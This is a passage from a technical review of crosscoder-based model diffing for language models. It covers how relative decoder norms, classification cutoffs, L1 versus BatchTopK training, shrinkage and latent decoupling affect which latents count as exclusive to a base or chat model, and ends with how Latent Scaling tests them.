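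The frequency pattern has at least one exception. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, with an ordinary dense model. The dense-only latents were active less often than the shared ones, and the norms did not fall clearly into three groups.

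### Why the outer groups sometimes match in size

In the Claude comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of latents in the two outer groups. There is no obvious reason for this balance, since fine-tuning might add many concepts and remove few, or do the reverse. They also found that the interpretable latents in the two groups were similar in kind. When they compared a base model with an assistant, for example, exclusive latents on both sides responded to text about chatbot behaviour.

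Their toy model did not reproduce this balance. When they gave one imaginary model more exclusive factors than the other, the crosscoder found correspondingly more exclusive latents for it. The open replications don't show the balance either. By Minder and colleagues' counts, both L1 crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B have two to three times as many chat-only latents as base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that the balance probably comes from their particular models or training set-up, including the mix of text, rather than from crosscoders themselves.

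One of the two explanations they considered was that their training text contained too many chat transcripts, which would bring out chatbot-related latents in both models. When they trained on pre-training text alone, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the two models still had about equal numbers of them.

The explanation that fared better is that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. For example, both models might have much the same feature for an assistant refusing a request, but the fine-tuned model might tie it more closely to the content of the request. To simulate this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues drew all factors from a common pool and gave each one a probability of being active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented factors with a low probability as exclusive latents, with equal numbers for each model.

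According to the penalty calculation, a concept that both models represent equally strongly can produce one chat-only and one base-only latent. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models, but the base model contains it on only 15% of the tokens where the chat model does. For a latent that follows the chat model's use of the concept, the average strength in the base model is 0.15, and the penalty reduces the base norm to zero. A latent that follows the base model's use loses its chat vector in the same way. Each such concept adds a latent to both outer groups, so their counts rise together. If this explains the Claude comparisons, balanced outer groups are a reason to doubt that their members are model-specific concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues claim only that it is a plausible partial explanation.

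In Gemma, the chat version's longer activations might explain some of the imbalance, because they also interact with the penalty. If every chat activation were 1.2 times as long, a concept with a base strength of 0.19 would have a chat strength of 0.228. Subtracting the penalty of 0.2 would leave a chat norm of 0.028 and a base norm of zero, so a concept that the models share exactly would become a chat-only latent. This difference in length could never turn a shared concept into a base-only latent. How much of the real imbalance arises this way is unknown.

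### The same models without the penalty

The best test of whether the penalty creates the outer groups is to train on the same activations without the penalty. Minder and colleagues did this with their BatchTopK crosscoder, which matches their L1 crosscoder in size and sparsity. The outer groups shrank from several thousand latents to fewer than 150, and the central group grew from roughly 73% of the dictionary to roughly 85%.

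They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two were base and chat versions of Llama models. The others were a Gemma chat model with a version fine-tuned on medical text, and a small reasoning model with a version that had received further reinforcement learning. In every pair, the L1 crosscoder found more latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model than the BatchTopK crosscoder did, and in the medical and reasoning pairs the BatchTopK crosscoder found none.

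Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean three-group pattern is an artifact of the loss function and not a meaningful distinction. The comparison supports this conclusion for the sharpness of the outer peaks, as does the calculation above.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about the models. The crosscoders differed in the initial length of their decoder vectors as well as in the penalty. Minder and colleagues used 0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK, and describe these values as crucial for convergence. More importantly, BatchTopK errs in the opposite direction from L1. Its loss doesn't remove a short base vector that reflects only a chance correlation, so a latent for a chat-specific concept can keep one. If that vector is more than a fifth as long as the chat vector, the latent falls outside the chat-only group. Nearly empty outer groups therefore don't show that the chat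 model has almost no concepts of its own. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw the same lack of extreme values between Llama and Qwen, two models trained separately.

Even in L1 crosscoders, a large outer group is a sign that the models differ, though it doesn't show that each latent in the group is a concept one model lacks. The L1 crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained had thousands of latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model in each of the three chat-tuning pairs, but only a few hundred in the medical pair and 59 in the reasoning pair. The comparison is rough because the training text differed between pairs. Still, when fine-tuning changes a model less, fewer concepts seem to differ enough in strength between the two models for the penalty to remove one decoder vector.

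The central peak is better evidence of common structure because it remains when the training rule changes. The evidence is still biased, though, since both rules favour latents that help to reconstruct both models at once. Without the penalty, latents don't pile up at exactly 0 and 1, so the histogram has no natural cutoff between strongly one-sided latents and exclusive ones.

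## Where should the line between shared and exclusive be drawn?

Published cutoffs for calling a latent exclusive differ almost fourfold in how long the shorter decoder vector can be relative to the longer one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set the strictest cutoff, calling a latent exclusive if its relative decoder norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05. They state this only in the caption of a plot of activation frequencies and give no formula or reason. If they used the sum form, which Jiralerspong and Bricken credit to them, the longer vector has to be more than 19 times as long as the shorter one. Under the max form, it would only have to be more than 10 times as long.

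Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive if its decoder norm in one model is only five times its norm in the other. In the max form, they count latents from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.9 to 1 as chat-only and from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. They don't explain why they chose these cutoffs either.

Lindsey and colleagues used a band from 0.3 to 0.7, which they called arbitrary. They used it in their crosscoder for the input and output of an MLP, to select latents present on both sides so they could compare the directions of the two vectors. A loose band does little harm there, but they did not intend it to define what two models share. For Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, they stated no cutoff and wrote that the three groups were obvious.

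The other two papers rank latents instead. Jiralerspong and Bricken take the 500 most extreme latents in each direction because norms of exactly zero almost never occur. This matches the 500 latents per class that they sampled from a rival design. Kassem and colleagues take the top three, reasoning that one or two latents usually account for most of the effect of a narrow fine-tuning and that a third allows for cases where more are involved.

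| Source | Rule | Form | Shorter vector as a fraction of the longer ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Exclusive: above 0.95 or below 0.05 | Not written out | Below 0.053 (sum) or 0.1 (max) |
| Minder and colleagues | Exclusive: 0 to 0.1 or 0.9 to 1 | Max | At most 0.2 |
| Minder and colleagues | Shared: 0.4 to 0.6 | Max | At least 0.8 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Present on both sides: 0.3 to 0.7 | Not written out | At least 0.43 (sum) or 0.6 (max) |
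| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Exclusive: 500 most extreme per model | Sum | Median 0.13 (Llama) and 0.21 (Qwen) |
| Kassem and colleagues | Candidates: top three | Sum | No fixed value |

A latent with $r=0.15$ is exclusive by Minder and colleagues' cutoff but fails Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' cutoff under either formula. A latent with $r=0.5$ belongs to none of Minder and colleagues' classes, and it falls inside Lindsey and colleagues' band only if they used the sum form.

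### Latents without a label

Minder and colleagues leave a wide gap between their classes, giving no label to a latent whose shorter decoder vector is between 20% and 80% as long as its longer one. They applied the same cutoffs to the two Gemma 2 2B crosscoders they trained and to the smaller one that Kissane and colleagues (2024) presented in *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*.

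| Crosscoder | All latents | Base-only | Chat-only | Shared | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 | 53,569 | 15,546 (21%) |
| BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 134 | 62,373 | 11,216 (15%) |
| Kissane and colleagues (L1) | 16,384 | 98 | 265 | 14,652 | 1,369 (8%) |

In all three crosscoders, unlabeled latents outnumber exclusive ones, by more than three to one in the L1 crosscoders and by about eighty to one in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Some of the unlabeled latents may be dead. If Minder and colleagues left the 7.8% of latents that are dead in their L1 crosscoder out of the class counts, about 9,800 live latents (14%) still have no label.

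The gap also affects any percentage calculated from these counts. Shared latents make up 73% of the L1 dictionary but 92% of its labeled latents.

More importantly, much of what fine-tuning changed may fall in the gap between shared and exclusive. Suppose chat-tuning doubles the strength of a concept that the base model already had. If the decoder norms reflect this accurately, the latent has $r=0.5$ and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}=0.75$, so it gets no label. Minder and colleagues cite studies suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing capabilities and rarely creates new ones. If that's right, a search limited to exclusive latents will miss many of the adjustments.

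### What happens when the cutoff moves

Minder and colleagues list the relative decoder norms of some individual latents and each one's rank among all chat-only latents. Readers can use these figures to estimate how many latents would remain chat-only under a stricter cutoff.

| Cutoff for chat-only | Largest $r$ allowed | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, max form | 0.2 | 3,176 | 134 |
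| 0.9, sum form | 0.111 | 2,598 to 2,685 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.95, max form | 0.1 | 1,963 to 2,557 | 1 |
| 0.95, sum form | 0.053 | Fewer than 1,963 | 0 |

Applying the 0.9 cutoff to the sum form instead of the max form removes less than a fifth of the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, but about 97% of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Most chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder lie well beyond the cutoff, while most in the BatchTopK crosscoder lie just past it. Even the most one-sided BatchTopK latent, which is active when a user states something false, has a base vector 9% as long as its chat vector. The count of 134 chat-only BatchTopK latents therefore depends heavily on the choice of 0.9 and can't serve as an estimate of how many concepts chat-tuning added.

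There is also evidence that 0.9 is too strict for BatchTopK crosscoders. Latent Scaling is a regression test of how well a latent's chat vector explains the base model's activations, and it gives two ratios that should both be low for a chat-specific latent. In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents have both ratios below 0.2, so at least 167 of them fail the norm cutoff. For Llama 3.1 8B, 382 latents meet the same standard and only 97 pass the norm cutoff. In the medical pair, where no latent passes, 13 meet it. (The 0.2 is a choice too. At 0.4, the count for Gemma rises from 301 to 979.)

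In the L1 crosscoder, a stricter cutoff can remove the wrong latents. Minder and colleagues describe four interpretable L1 latents that are clearly chat-specific according to Latent Scaling. One is active when a user asks for something beyond the model's knowledge, and another is active on questions about Gemma itself. On one of Latent Scaling's two ratios, all four are in the best 3% of the 3,176 chat-only latents. But their relative decoder norms, from 0.903 to 0.947, are in the bottom 20%, so a max-form cutoff of 0.95 would discard all four. The same cutoff would keep a latent for complex ethical questions, which has a value of 0.964 but does worse on both ratios.

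Because five hand-picked latents are too few to settle the matter, a broader check by Minder and colleagues is also relevant. They took the 100 latents with the lowest values on one of the Latent Scaling ratios, checked each one's rank by relative decoder norm, and found only a limited correlation. They conclude that moving the norm cutoff gives substantially different latents from those that Latent Scaling selects. For an L1 crosscoder, then, no choice of cutoff can fix the classification, because the problem is how the norm orders the latents.

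Ranking latents by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is more informative in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ into a higher and a lower half. They added each half's chat-side contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Near the start of a response, the higher half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half, or did worse.

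The better BatchTopK half contains 1,588 latents, and at most 134 of them pass the 0.9 cutoff. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 50% came from those 134 rather than the rest. Repeating it with the top 134, 500 and 1,000 latents would show where further latents stop adding anything, and that point would be a much better basis for a cutoff than a round number.

### Fixed cutoffs and rankings

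A fixed cutoff makes counts comparable across pairs of models, provided the crosscoders use the same formula, the same training rule and a similar normalisation of activations. It is also the only one of the usual methods that can return an empty list, which is useful if fine-tuning really added nothing. But a BatchTopK crosscoder can also return an empty list because its latents keep short decoder vectors for the other model, and the 13 latents in the medical pair suggest that this happens.

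Minder and colleagues ran into this difficulty when comparing their two Gemma crosscoders. To compare equal numbers of latents, they dropped the cutoff for BatchTopK and used the top 3,176 latents by rank, of which 3,042 are below 0.9.

Ranking latents always yields candidates to examine, and neither the choice of formula nor a uniform difference in activation length changes the order. But a ranking doesn't show how exclusive the selected latents are. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, the medians imply that at least half of the 500 most Qwen-leaning latents miss a cutoff of 0.1 under either formula. At least half of the 500 most Llama-leaning latents pass a cutoff of 0.9 under the max formula, but at least half fail it under the sum formula. Jiralerspong and Bricken nonetheless treat all 1,000 as the exclusive latents of the standard crosscoder. This is reasonable for their purpose of giving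 the standard design its best candidates in a comparison with their own, but it doesn't show that each model has 500 concepts of its own. Taking equal numbers from both ends also hides any imbalance between the models.

The length of the list also matters. For most of the ten fine-tuned models that Kassem and colleagues studied, only the top-ranked latent caused the trained behaviour, and the other two in the top three had no systematic effect. If they had taken the top 500, nearly all of those latents would presumably have been irrelevant. A list of one would have missed the second important latent in some models, such as those fine-tuned on harmful advice, where one latent controlled the harmful behaviour and another controlled refusals.

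A ranking alone doesn't show whether its top latent is remarkable. Kassem and colleagues provide a baseline by training their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Outside the reserved shared block, every latent's relative norm fell between 0.492 and 0.506 in the sum form, so a latent's two decoder vectors never differed in length by more than about 3%. Ranking these latents would still produce a top three, with values near 0.506, but those values would mean nothing because the two models are identical.

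The null range is far narrower than the shared band of Minder and colleagues, which allows a difference of 20%, so a latent can count as shared and still differ between the models by much more than training noise. However, two identical copies are an easy control because they produce the same activations on every text, whereas any real fine-tuning changes many activations slightly, including in ways that don't matter. Two models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds would give a more realistic range. The range also applies only to the kind of crosscoder that produced it. An L1 crosscoder would need its own null test, because its loss can be the same whether it represents a common concept with one shared latent or with a separate exclusive latent for each model.

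### Cutoffs from the histogram

If the histogram has three peaks, the cutoffs can go in the valleys between them. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares base models with their aligned versions, automates a version of this. It fits the cutoffs for each crosscoder separately using a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a histogram as a sum of bell curves. Latents below the lowest cutoff count as base-only, those above the highest count as aligned-only, and further cutoffs divide the latents in between. The usual cutoff in such a model is the point where a latent is equally likely to belong to either of two neighboring curves.

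Cutoffs set from the histogram adapt to differences in scale, because they move when the whole histogram shifts. But "aligned-only" can then mean something different in each run, so counts cannot be compared across runs unless the cutoffs are published with them.

A three-curve mixture fits three curves to any histogram, even one with a single peak. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, the outer curves may describe the shoulders of the central peak, and the mixture will then label ordinary latents as exclusive. In an L1 crosscoder, many latents can sit at almost exactly 0 or 1, and a bell curve fitted to one of these clusters can become so narrow that latents slightly further in are assigned to another group. Before relying on the fitted cutoffs, one should check that three curves describe the histogram better than one or two.

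The position of a valley even depends on the formula for the ratio. Let $p(r)$ be the density of latents at each value of $r$, on the side where the chat vector is longer. In the max form the height of the histogram is proportional to $p(r)$, because $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ changes at a constant rate with $r$. In the sum form it is proportional to

$$p(r)\,(1+r)^2.$$

The extra factor grows from 1 at the outer end to 4 at the centre. A part of the distribution that is flat in the max form therefore slopes down towards the outer peak in the sum form, and a valley moves outwards. For example, if $p(r)$ is proportional to $0.1+(r-0.5)^2$, the lowest point is at $r=0.5$ in the max form and at about $r=0.43$ in the sum form. If the line is drawn at the lowest point, latents between these two values change class even though the models and the crosscoder are the same. The shift is small when the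 valley is deep and sharp, and large when it is shallow, which is also when the line is hardest to place.

### Doing without a line

One can also use the ratio directly, without sorting latents into categories. *fmxcoders* (2026) does something similar for crosscoders that cover many layers of one model. It extends the relative decoder norm to any number of layers as a "norm coherence" score, meant to show whether a latent spans several layers or depends on a single dominant one. It then compares designs by the distribution of that score.

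For two models, keeping the decoder-norm ratio instead of converting it to a label avoids leaving a fifth of the L1 dictionary unlabelled, and it shows when a concept has doubled in strength. This works only where differences in the ratio are meaningful, which is more plausible for BatchTopK than for L1. Once the L1 penalty has pushed the ratios of two latents to exactly 1, no later analysis of the ratio can distinguish them. A uniform difference in activation length between the models is also a bigger problem when using the ratio itself than when using a ranking.

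An auditor with limited time still has to choose a cutoff. For a BatchTopK crosscoder, the most defensible procedure is probably to rank the latents by decoder-norm ratio, discard any within the range of a null test, and read down the list until steering or a similar test stops finding effects. The cutoff then depends on the results for that pair of models, and publishing each latent's ratio lets others apply a different one.

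## Does a near-zero decoder norm mean that the other model lacks the concept?

A latent's base decoder vector can have a near-zero norm even when the base model represents the concept. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this can happen in an L1 crosscoder. In Complete Shrinkage, the L1 penalty removes the base vector and no other latent replaces it, so the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. In Latent Decoupling, other latents already reconstruct the concept for the base model, so this latent is not needed there.

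Minder and colleagues began to doubt the chat-only label when they could interpret relatively few of the chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) write in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that most of these latents looked like noise.

### Complete Shrinkage

In the simplified calculation above, the L1 penalty reduces each decoder norm by 0.2, to a minimum of 0, so a concept with strengths of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets norms of 0.8 and 0. The concept is still present in the base activations, but the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct it there. Whenever the latent is active at strength 1, the base model's reconstruction error therefore includes a component of length 0.15 in the concept's direction.

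Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same problem, which researchers call shrinkage or feature suppression, and it makes their reconstructions somewhat too weak. It also affects the chat vector in the example, where it leaves a piece of length 0.2 in the chat error, more than it leaves in the base error. But a reader could easily conclude that the base model lacks the concept because its vector has length zero, while nobody would conclude this about the chat model, whose vector still has length 0.8.

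Dumas and colleagues write that the penalty can remove the base vector of a concept that is only slightly more important in the chat model. In the simplified calculation, this happens only when the concept is faint. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.9, for example, give norms of 0.8 and 0.7, so the latent counts as shared. When a concept is strong in the chat model, then, Complete Shrinkage exaggerates a difference between the models that is real and fairly large.

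### Latent Decoupling

Decoupling doesn't require any difference in strength. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly and on exactly the same tokens. A single shared latent $j$ can represent it, with activation $\alpha$ and decoder vectors $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. So can two exclusive latents, $p$ and $q$, that both have activation $\alpha$ on the same tokens:

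$$d_p^{\text{base}}=d_j^{\text{base}},\quad d_p^{\text{chat}}=0,\qquad d_q^{\text{base}}=0,\quad d_q^{\text{chat}}=d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

The base reconstruction receives $\alpha\,d_j^{\text{base}}$ in both cases, either from $j$ or from $p$, and the chat reconstruction receives $\alpha\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$ from $j$ or from $q$. The L1 penalty is also the same, because

$$\alpha\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)=\alpha\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+0\right)+\alpha\left(0+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

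The pair and the shared latent give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, so replacing the pair with the shared latent wouldn't lower the loss. If training ends with the pair, $p$ gets the label base-only and $q$ gets the label chat-only, even though the two models are identical.

The least-squares formula also gives $q$ a base vector of zero, because $p$ has left nothing of this concept unreconstructed.

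Other ways of splitting the two vectors also give the same loss. Let $p$ have a fraction $s$ of the base vector and $1-s$ of the chat vector, and let $q$ have the rest of each. The reconstructions and the penalty are the same for every $s$ from 0 to 1. At $s=1$ the two latents are fully exclusive, and at $s=0.5$ they are identical shared latents. If the original vectors were equally long, $s=0.9$ gives relative decoder norms of 0.1 and 0.9 in the sum form. A pair of duplicate latents can therefore have any relative decoder norm at the same loss, so the value gives no information about the models.

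The base model's part of a concept can also come from several latents that point in different directions. A chat-only latent for refusing medical questions might correspond to separate base latents for refusals and for medicine. The tie is then no longer exact, because the lengths of vectors that point in different directions add up to more than the length of their sum. Two perpendicular vectors of length 0.71 sum to a vector of length 1, but the penalty applies to their total length, 1.41. This kind of decoupling presumably occurs mainly where the base latents are active on the same tokens anyway.

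### When the models use a concept on different tokens

A concept can have the same direction in both models and still be active on partly different text. Minder and colleagues divide its activity into a part common to both models, a part only in the chat model, and a part only in the base model. For interpretation, they consider it ideal to have one shared latent for the common part and one exclusive latent for each of the other two parts.

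Suppose a concept has strength 1 whenever it is present. Both models represent it on 600 tokens, only the chat model on another 200, and only the base model on a further 200. To show which arrangement training would produce, the table compares the three latents with two alternatives, ignoring the small amount by which an L1 penalty shortens each vector.

| Arrangement | Places used in the dictionary | Total squared error | L1 penalty | Latent activations, summed over tokens |
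|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 | 200 | $1{,}600\lambda$ | 1,000 |
| One chat-only and one base-only latent | 2 | 0 | $1{,}600\lambda$ | 1,600 |
| One shared, one chat-only and one base-only latent | 3 | 0 | $1{,}600\lambda$ | 1,000 |

In the two-latent arrangement, the chat-only latent is active on all 800 tokens where the chat model has the concept, and the base-only latent is active on all 800 where the base model has it, so both are active on the 600 common tokens. A single shared latent does best when it is active at full strength on the common tokens and at half strength on the other 400, which leaves an error of half the concept's length in each model on each of those 400 tokens.

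Minder and colleagues point out that the L1 loss is the same for two latents as for three. But using two leaves a latent free for another concept. If latents are scarce, an L1 crosscoder should therefore tend to learn the two exclusive latents whenever the models use a concept on partly different tokens. When the models use it on exactly the same tokens, scarcity favors one shared latent, because it can replace two exclusive ones. Decoupling should thus be most common for concepts whose use differs between the models.

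In the example, the chat-only label is then correct for 200 of the 800 tokens on which the latent is active. On the other 600, the base model represents the concept just as strongly, so the label would be wrong for about three quarters of the tokens in a random sample read by an auditor.

### Twin latents in the Gemma crosscoder

If decoupling occurs in practice, some chat-only latents should have a base-only twin that points in the same direction. Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in their L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B by comparing the chat vector of every chat-only latent with the base vector of every base-only latent. Of these 4.6 million pairs, 109 had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Chance can't explain these matches, even across so many comparisons, because two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.9 still allows an angle of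 about 26 degrees, so the two directions in a pair may be close but not identical.

They then measured whether the two latents in each pair are active on the same text. Their activation divergence score works as follows:

1. Find the highest activation that either latent reaches, after multiplying each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder norms.
2. Count the tokens on which at least one latent is above 70% of that maximum.
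3. Count the tokens on which one latent is above 70% and the other is below 30%.
4. Divide the count from step 3 by the count from step 2.

The score ranges from 0, when the latents are never strongly active apart, to 1, when they are strongly active only apart. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some of these almost exclusively so. The other pairs overlapped more, some of them substantially.

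The score ignores activations below 30% of the pair's maximum, so it can make two latents look more separate than they are. If one latent's activation is always a quarter of its twin's, the pair scores 1 even though both are active on exactly the same tokens. The 60% is therefore a rough figure, although it fits the expectation that decoupling mostly affects concepts that the models use differently.

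Minder and colleagues treat the overlapping pairs as direct evidence of decoupling, since a shared latent could have covered the text on which both latents activate. They take pairs with scores near 1 to suggest that both models encode a concept in the same way but use it in separate contexts. For such a concept, two exclusive latents accurately describe when each model uses it. The base model still has the concept, despite the chat-only latent's missing base vector, but uses it on other inputs, where the base-only twin activates.

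The toy model of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same pattern. An old concept's move to new contexts might matter a great deal to an auditor, perhaps more than a new concept would, but it needs a different description.

The 109 pairs include at most 3.4% of the 3,176 chat-only latents, whereas Minder and colleagues classify roughly two thirds as false using Latent Scaling. A search for twins can find only the simplest kind of decoupling, in which one base-only latent matches one chat-only latent. It misses Complete Shrinkage, which leaves no twin to find, and concepts that several latents jointly reconstruct on the base side.

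A twin search also requires directions in the two models to be comparable. They usually are for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. For separately trained models such as Llama and Qwen, neither a high nor a low cosine is informative without a map from one activation space to the other.

### Why BatchTopK changes the outcome

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder norms, so its loss does not push a useful base vector to zero. In the Complete Shrinkage example, the best norms without a penalty are the true strengths, 1.0 and 0.15. The base vector therefore stays nonzero, and the ratio of the norms shows how weak the concept is in the base model.

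The latent would still count as chat-only because its relative decoder norm in the max form is 0.925, above the 0.9 cutoff that Minder and colleagues use. BatchTopK prevents the penalty from erasing the base vector, but the cutoff classifies a weak concept as absent if its vector is no more than a fifth as long as its counterpart.

BatchTopK works against decoupling because it limits the number of active latents. Wherever both models have the concept, a shared latent uses one activation, while a pair of exclusive latents uses two. In the table, the pair uses 1,600 activations and the three-latent arrangement uses 1,000, which leaves 600 for reconstructing something else.

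The ranking also favors the shared latent over the pair of exclusive latents, because it multiplies each activation by the sum of the latent's decoder norms. If every nonzero decoder vector has length 1 and every activation is 1, the shared latent scores 2 and each exclusive latent scores 1. If the cutoff for a batch is 1.5, the shared latent is kept and both exclusive latents are dropped.

According to Dumas and colleagues, the underlying difference is that the L1 penalty limits total activation strength, while BatchTopK limits the number of active latents. They expect other methods that control this number directly, such as TopK and JumpReLU, to work similarly. Kassem and colleagues cite both shrinkage and decoupling as reasons for using BatchTopK instead of L1.

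Minder and colleagues repeated the search for matching directions in their BatchTopK crosscoder. This time they compared the chat-only latents with all latents whose relative decoder norm was below 0.6, which includes most shared latents as well as the base-only ones. They found no pair with a cosine above 0.9. The crosscoder has only 134 chat-only latents, but at the L1 crosscoder's rate of 3.4%, four or five of them should have had a match. The chance of finding none would be around 1%, so this is reasonable evidence that BatchTopK reduces decoupling.

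The same result also counts against the paper's prediction that BatchTopK encourages the three-latent arrangement. In that arrangement, the chat-only latent points in the same direction as the shared latent, so the search should have found the two together. Results from the L1 crosscoder suggest that Gemma has such concepts, with one direction and partly different contexts, but they don't appear among the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents.

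Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the three-latent arrangement takes up more of the dictionary's limited places. In the table, one shared latent uses the same 1,000 activations as the three-latent arrangement but takes up one place instead of three. It removes seven eighths of the 1,600 units of squared error that would remain if no latent represented the concept. A crosscoder that is short of places may well learn the single latent instead. The concept would then look shared, with equal norms, and the labels would not show that chat-tuning had changed when the model uses it. Alternatively, the chat-side latents may exist but have been left out of the search because their base vectors are slightly too long for the 0.9 cutoff.

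### The bias towards shared latents

The limit on active latents that helps BatchTopK avoid false exclusive latents also disfavors true ones. In Minder and colleagues' example, a shared latent reduces each model's loss by 0.6, and an exclusive latent reduces one model's loss by 1.0. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive latent does more for its own model. The exclusive latent would have to reduce that model's loss by more than 1.2, twice the shared latent's reduction there, to be favored instead.

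Minder and colleagues worried that this would crowd out important concepts introduced by fine-tuning, so they tried selecting latents separately for the chat and base models. Their variant ranks latents for each model by activation times decoder norm in that model, and gives each model its own budget of $k$. An exclusive latent then competes only for places in its own model's budget, and a shared latent's norm in the other model doesn't raise its rank there.

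As they expected, the variant produced more chat-only latents. But the additional ones showed more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed Latent Scaling's tests did not rise. The separate budgets may explain this. A shared latent uses one place in the base model's budget and one in the chat model's, and so does a pair of exclusive latents. As in an L1 crosscoder, the sparsity constraint therefore doesn't favour the shared latent over the pair, so decoupling can occur. Minder and colleagues conclude that the ordinary version's bias towards shared latents helps prevent false chat-only latents.

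They also tried ranking latents by the joint norm of the two decoder vectors instead of the sum of their norms. This reduces a shared latent's advantage in the ranking from a factor of 2 to 1.41 when its vectors are equally long, but it didn't yield more chat-specific latents either. Most of the bias may therefore come from the reconstruction error, which a shared latent reduces in both models regardless of the ranking.

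Jiralerspong and Bricken describe a different remedy, which adapts Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' reserved shared latents to BatchTopK. They reserve 10% of the dictionary for latents with identical decoder vectors in both models and allow proportionally more of these to be active at once. Researchers then apply the relative decoder norm only to the other 90%.

Dumas and colleagues found evidence that the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder misses real differences. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the chat model's activations alone and another on the difference between the chat and base activations. Measured by Latent Scaling, both had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. In both, chat-specific latents were active about as often as shared ones, whereas in the crosscoder they were active more often. The autoencoder trained on differences also captured more of what distinguishes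 the models' behaviour. Adding its reconstruction to the base activations closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A short list of chat-only latents from a BatchTopK crosscoder may therefore be far from complete, even if few of its entries are false.

### New concepts and old concepts in new contexts

Even without shrinkage or decoupling, a crosscoder latent can be labeled chat-only when the base model already represents its concept. In the three-latent arrangement, the chat-only latent covers the 200 tokens on which only the chat model uses the concept. Its base vector is correctly zero because the base model doesn't represent the concept on those tokens, although it does on 800 others. The latent would have the same norms if chat-tuning had created the concept.

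Minder and colleagues call their inability to separate these cases a significant limitation and attribute it to the crosscoder's architecture. Each latent has a single activation for both models, so when a concept is active in only one model, the crosscoder has to represent the difference with another latent or leave it as error.

Dumas and colleagues see some value in this behaviour. An autoencoder trained only on the chat model could use one latent for a concept's old and new contexts, and the new use would be hard to notice. They expect a crosscoder to give the new use a chat-specific latent, which would make it easier to notice. An auditor would still have to check whether the concept itself is new.

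The code repository *Tied Crosscoder*, by aranguri, implements a variant that addresses the limitation by letting a latent have different activations in the two models. A concept that has moved to new contexts can then remain a single latent, and comparing its activations shows where each model uses it. With an ordinary crosscoder, one has to search for the chat-only latent's direction in the base model on text where the latent is inactive, because its decoder norms depend only on tokens where it is active.

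## How does Latent Scaling check an exclusive latent?

Latent Scaling uses regression to measure how strongly a chat-only latent's chat decoder vector appears in the base model's activations on the tokens where the latent is active. This works even if the latent's base decoder vector is very short. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in a workshop paper, *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders*, basing it on a correction that Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had proposed for shrinkage in sparse autoencoders. Minder and colleagues published the fuller results at NeurIPS 2025.

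### Fitting the scale

The procedure for one latent has four steps:

1. Run both models on a large sample of text and record the latent's activation $f_i$ on each token $i$. Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens for Gemma 2 2B.
2. Find the number $\beta^{\text{base}}$ for which $\beta f_i\,d^{\text{chat}}$ comes as close as possible to the base model's vector $y_i$, summed over all tokens.
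3. Find $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way, using the chat model's vectors.
4. Divide the two to get $\nu=\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$.

$\nu$ should be near 0 for a latent that only the chat model uses and near 1 for a latent that both models use equally.

No iterative training is necessary, because the best $\beta$ has a closed form. The quantity to minimise is $\sum_i\|\beta f_i\,d^{\text{chat}}-y_i\|^2$, and setting its derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

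$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i)}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

The dot product $d^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i$ measures how far the model's vector $y_i$ points in the latent's direction on token $i$. The coefficient $\beta$ averages this over tokens, giving more weight to those where the latent is more active.

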